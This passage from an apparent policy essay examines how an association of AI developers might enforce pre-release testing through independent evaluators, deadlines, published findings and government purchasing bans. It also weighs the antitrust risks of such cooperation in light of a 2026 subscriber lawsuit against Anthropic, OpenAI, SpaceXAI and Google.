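- **Auditor access.** The association chooses the evaluator and pays it from members' dues. Each developer must give the evaluator the same access to models and records that its own risk team has.
- **Fixed deadlines.** The evaluator has at least 20 business days with a model before release. Anyone with specific evidence may complain. The developer has seven days to reply, and a panel with no industry members decides the case within 30 days.
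- **Published findings.** The panel publishes its decision and describes anything that the developer has redacted.
- **Purchasing bans.** Member governments sign no new contracts with a developer in breach until it completes the missing tests.

Twenty days may not be enough, but it is twice what METR had for its own tests of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) was not paid for that assessment and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

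Under the amended rules, the evaluator runs the cyber tests and knows on the day of the release that they are unfinished, so the association does not have to wait for a complaint. The researcher's evidence is still useful because it shows that the model can do something the unfinished tests might have revealed.

The developer replies within a week that its employees ran equivalent tests. The evaluator can search the records for those tests. If there are none, the panel can find a breach within a month and publish its decision, without a vote by the developer's rivals. The researcher gets an answer, and other companies learn what the rule means.

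In a harder dispute, the developer finishes the tests late and says the results show the model is safe, but the evaluator disagrees. The panel can easily decide that the developer missed a deadline. It can judge the danger only if members have already agreed on a method and a threshold, and for some risks nobody has a reliable method. The developer may also redact the evidence outsiders would need to judge for themselves.

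The purchasing ban will work only if the developer's important government customers belong to the association and apply the ban. A defense ministry that relies on the developer's model may ask for an exception. The State Department appears to have let some security companies win work before they joined the private security Association, even though many other companies could have done the work. Private customers can keep buying from the developer despite the ban.

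The developer can also resign after receiving the complaint. The evaluator then loses access, perhaps before it has searched the records. The association could use an enforceable contract to extend members' duties for six months after they resign. That would stop a member from escaping a current case, but a developer that did not want to be bound could still refuse to sign. If a developer had released the model for download, neither it nor the association could recall the copies.

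The amended rules would therefore be much better at showing that a member broke a testing promise than at getting a dangerous model off the market.

### Why rivals may hesitate to agree

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and a good purpose does not automatically make such an agreement lawful. If all the leading developers agree to wait for tests, their agreement also affects when customers get new products.

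Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

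The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. These are only allegations, and several executives supporting the same idea may not legally count as an agreement. But a company's lawyers could reasonably become more cautious about signing a joint code.

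The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. In their complaint, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". This distinction may make sense in antitrust law, but it leaves the safety problem unsolved, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

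Anthropic's safety policy shows how fragile individual promises can be. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A carefully designed testing code carries less antitrust risk than an agreed slowdown. If the code requires every developer to run certain tests, each can still start early, hire more testers and release its model when it finishes. A ban on releasing any model before September is much closer to the conduct that the plaintiffs describe. The 20-day period in the example lies between the two, because it delays every member's release by a fixed minimum.

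Companies could also get into trouble by sharing plans for unreleased models or by voting to punish a competitor. The evaluator could prevent the first problem by keeping each company's information from the others, and a panel without industry members would help with the second. Purchasing bans would be safer if each government decided on its own whether to apply them.

A state convenor would reduce the antitrust risk somewhat, because it could set the agenda, keep prices and release dates out of the discussions, and give governments and civil society a real vote. The agreement would then look less like the "private self-serving agreements" that the plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, condemned. But it would still be an agreement between competitors, and a government's participation would not make it legal.

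Switzerland could not protect American companies from American law. US courts may excuse conduct that a foreign government has compelled, but Switzerland would only be inviting companies to sign a voluntary code. It also could not grant the "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that Amodei wanted from the US government. Altman said OpenAI did not think developers needed to wait for an exemption before starting work.

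The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Washington for an exemption or for regulation. But President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and his signature on the Joint Commitment later that month did not change antitrust law. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published "AI & Antitrust", in which most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Developers could learn from such guidance which kinds of cooperation the government was unlikely to challenge. Subscribers could still sue, so companies that wanted full protection would need Congress to pass a law.
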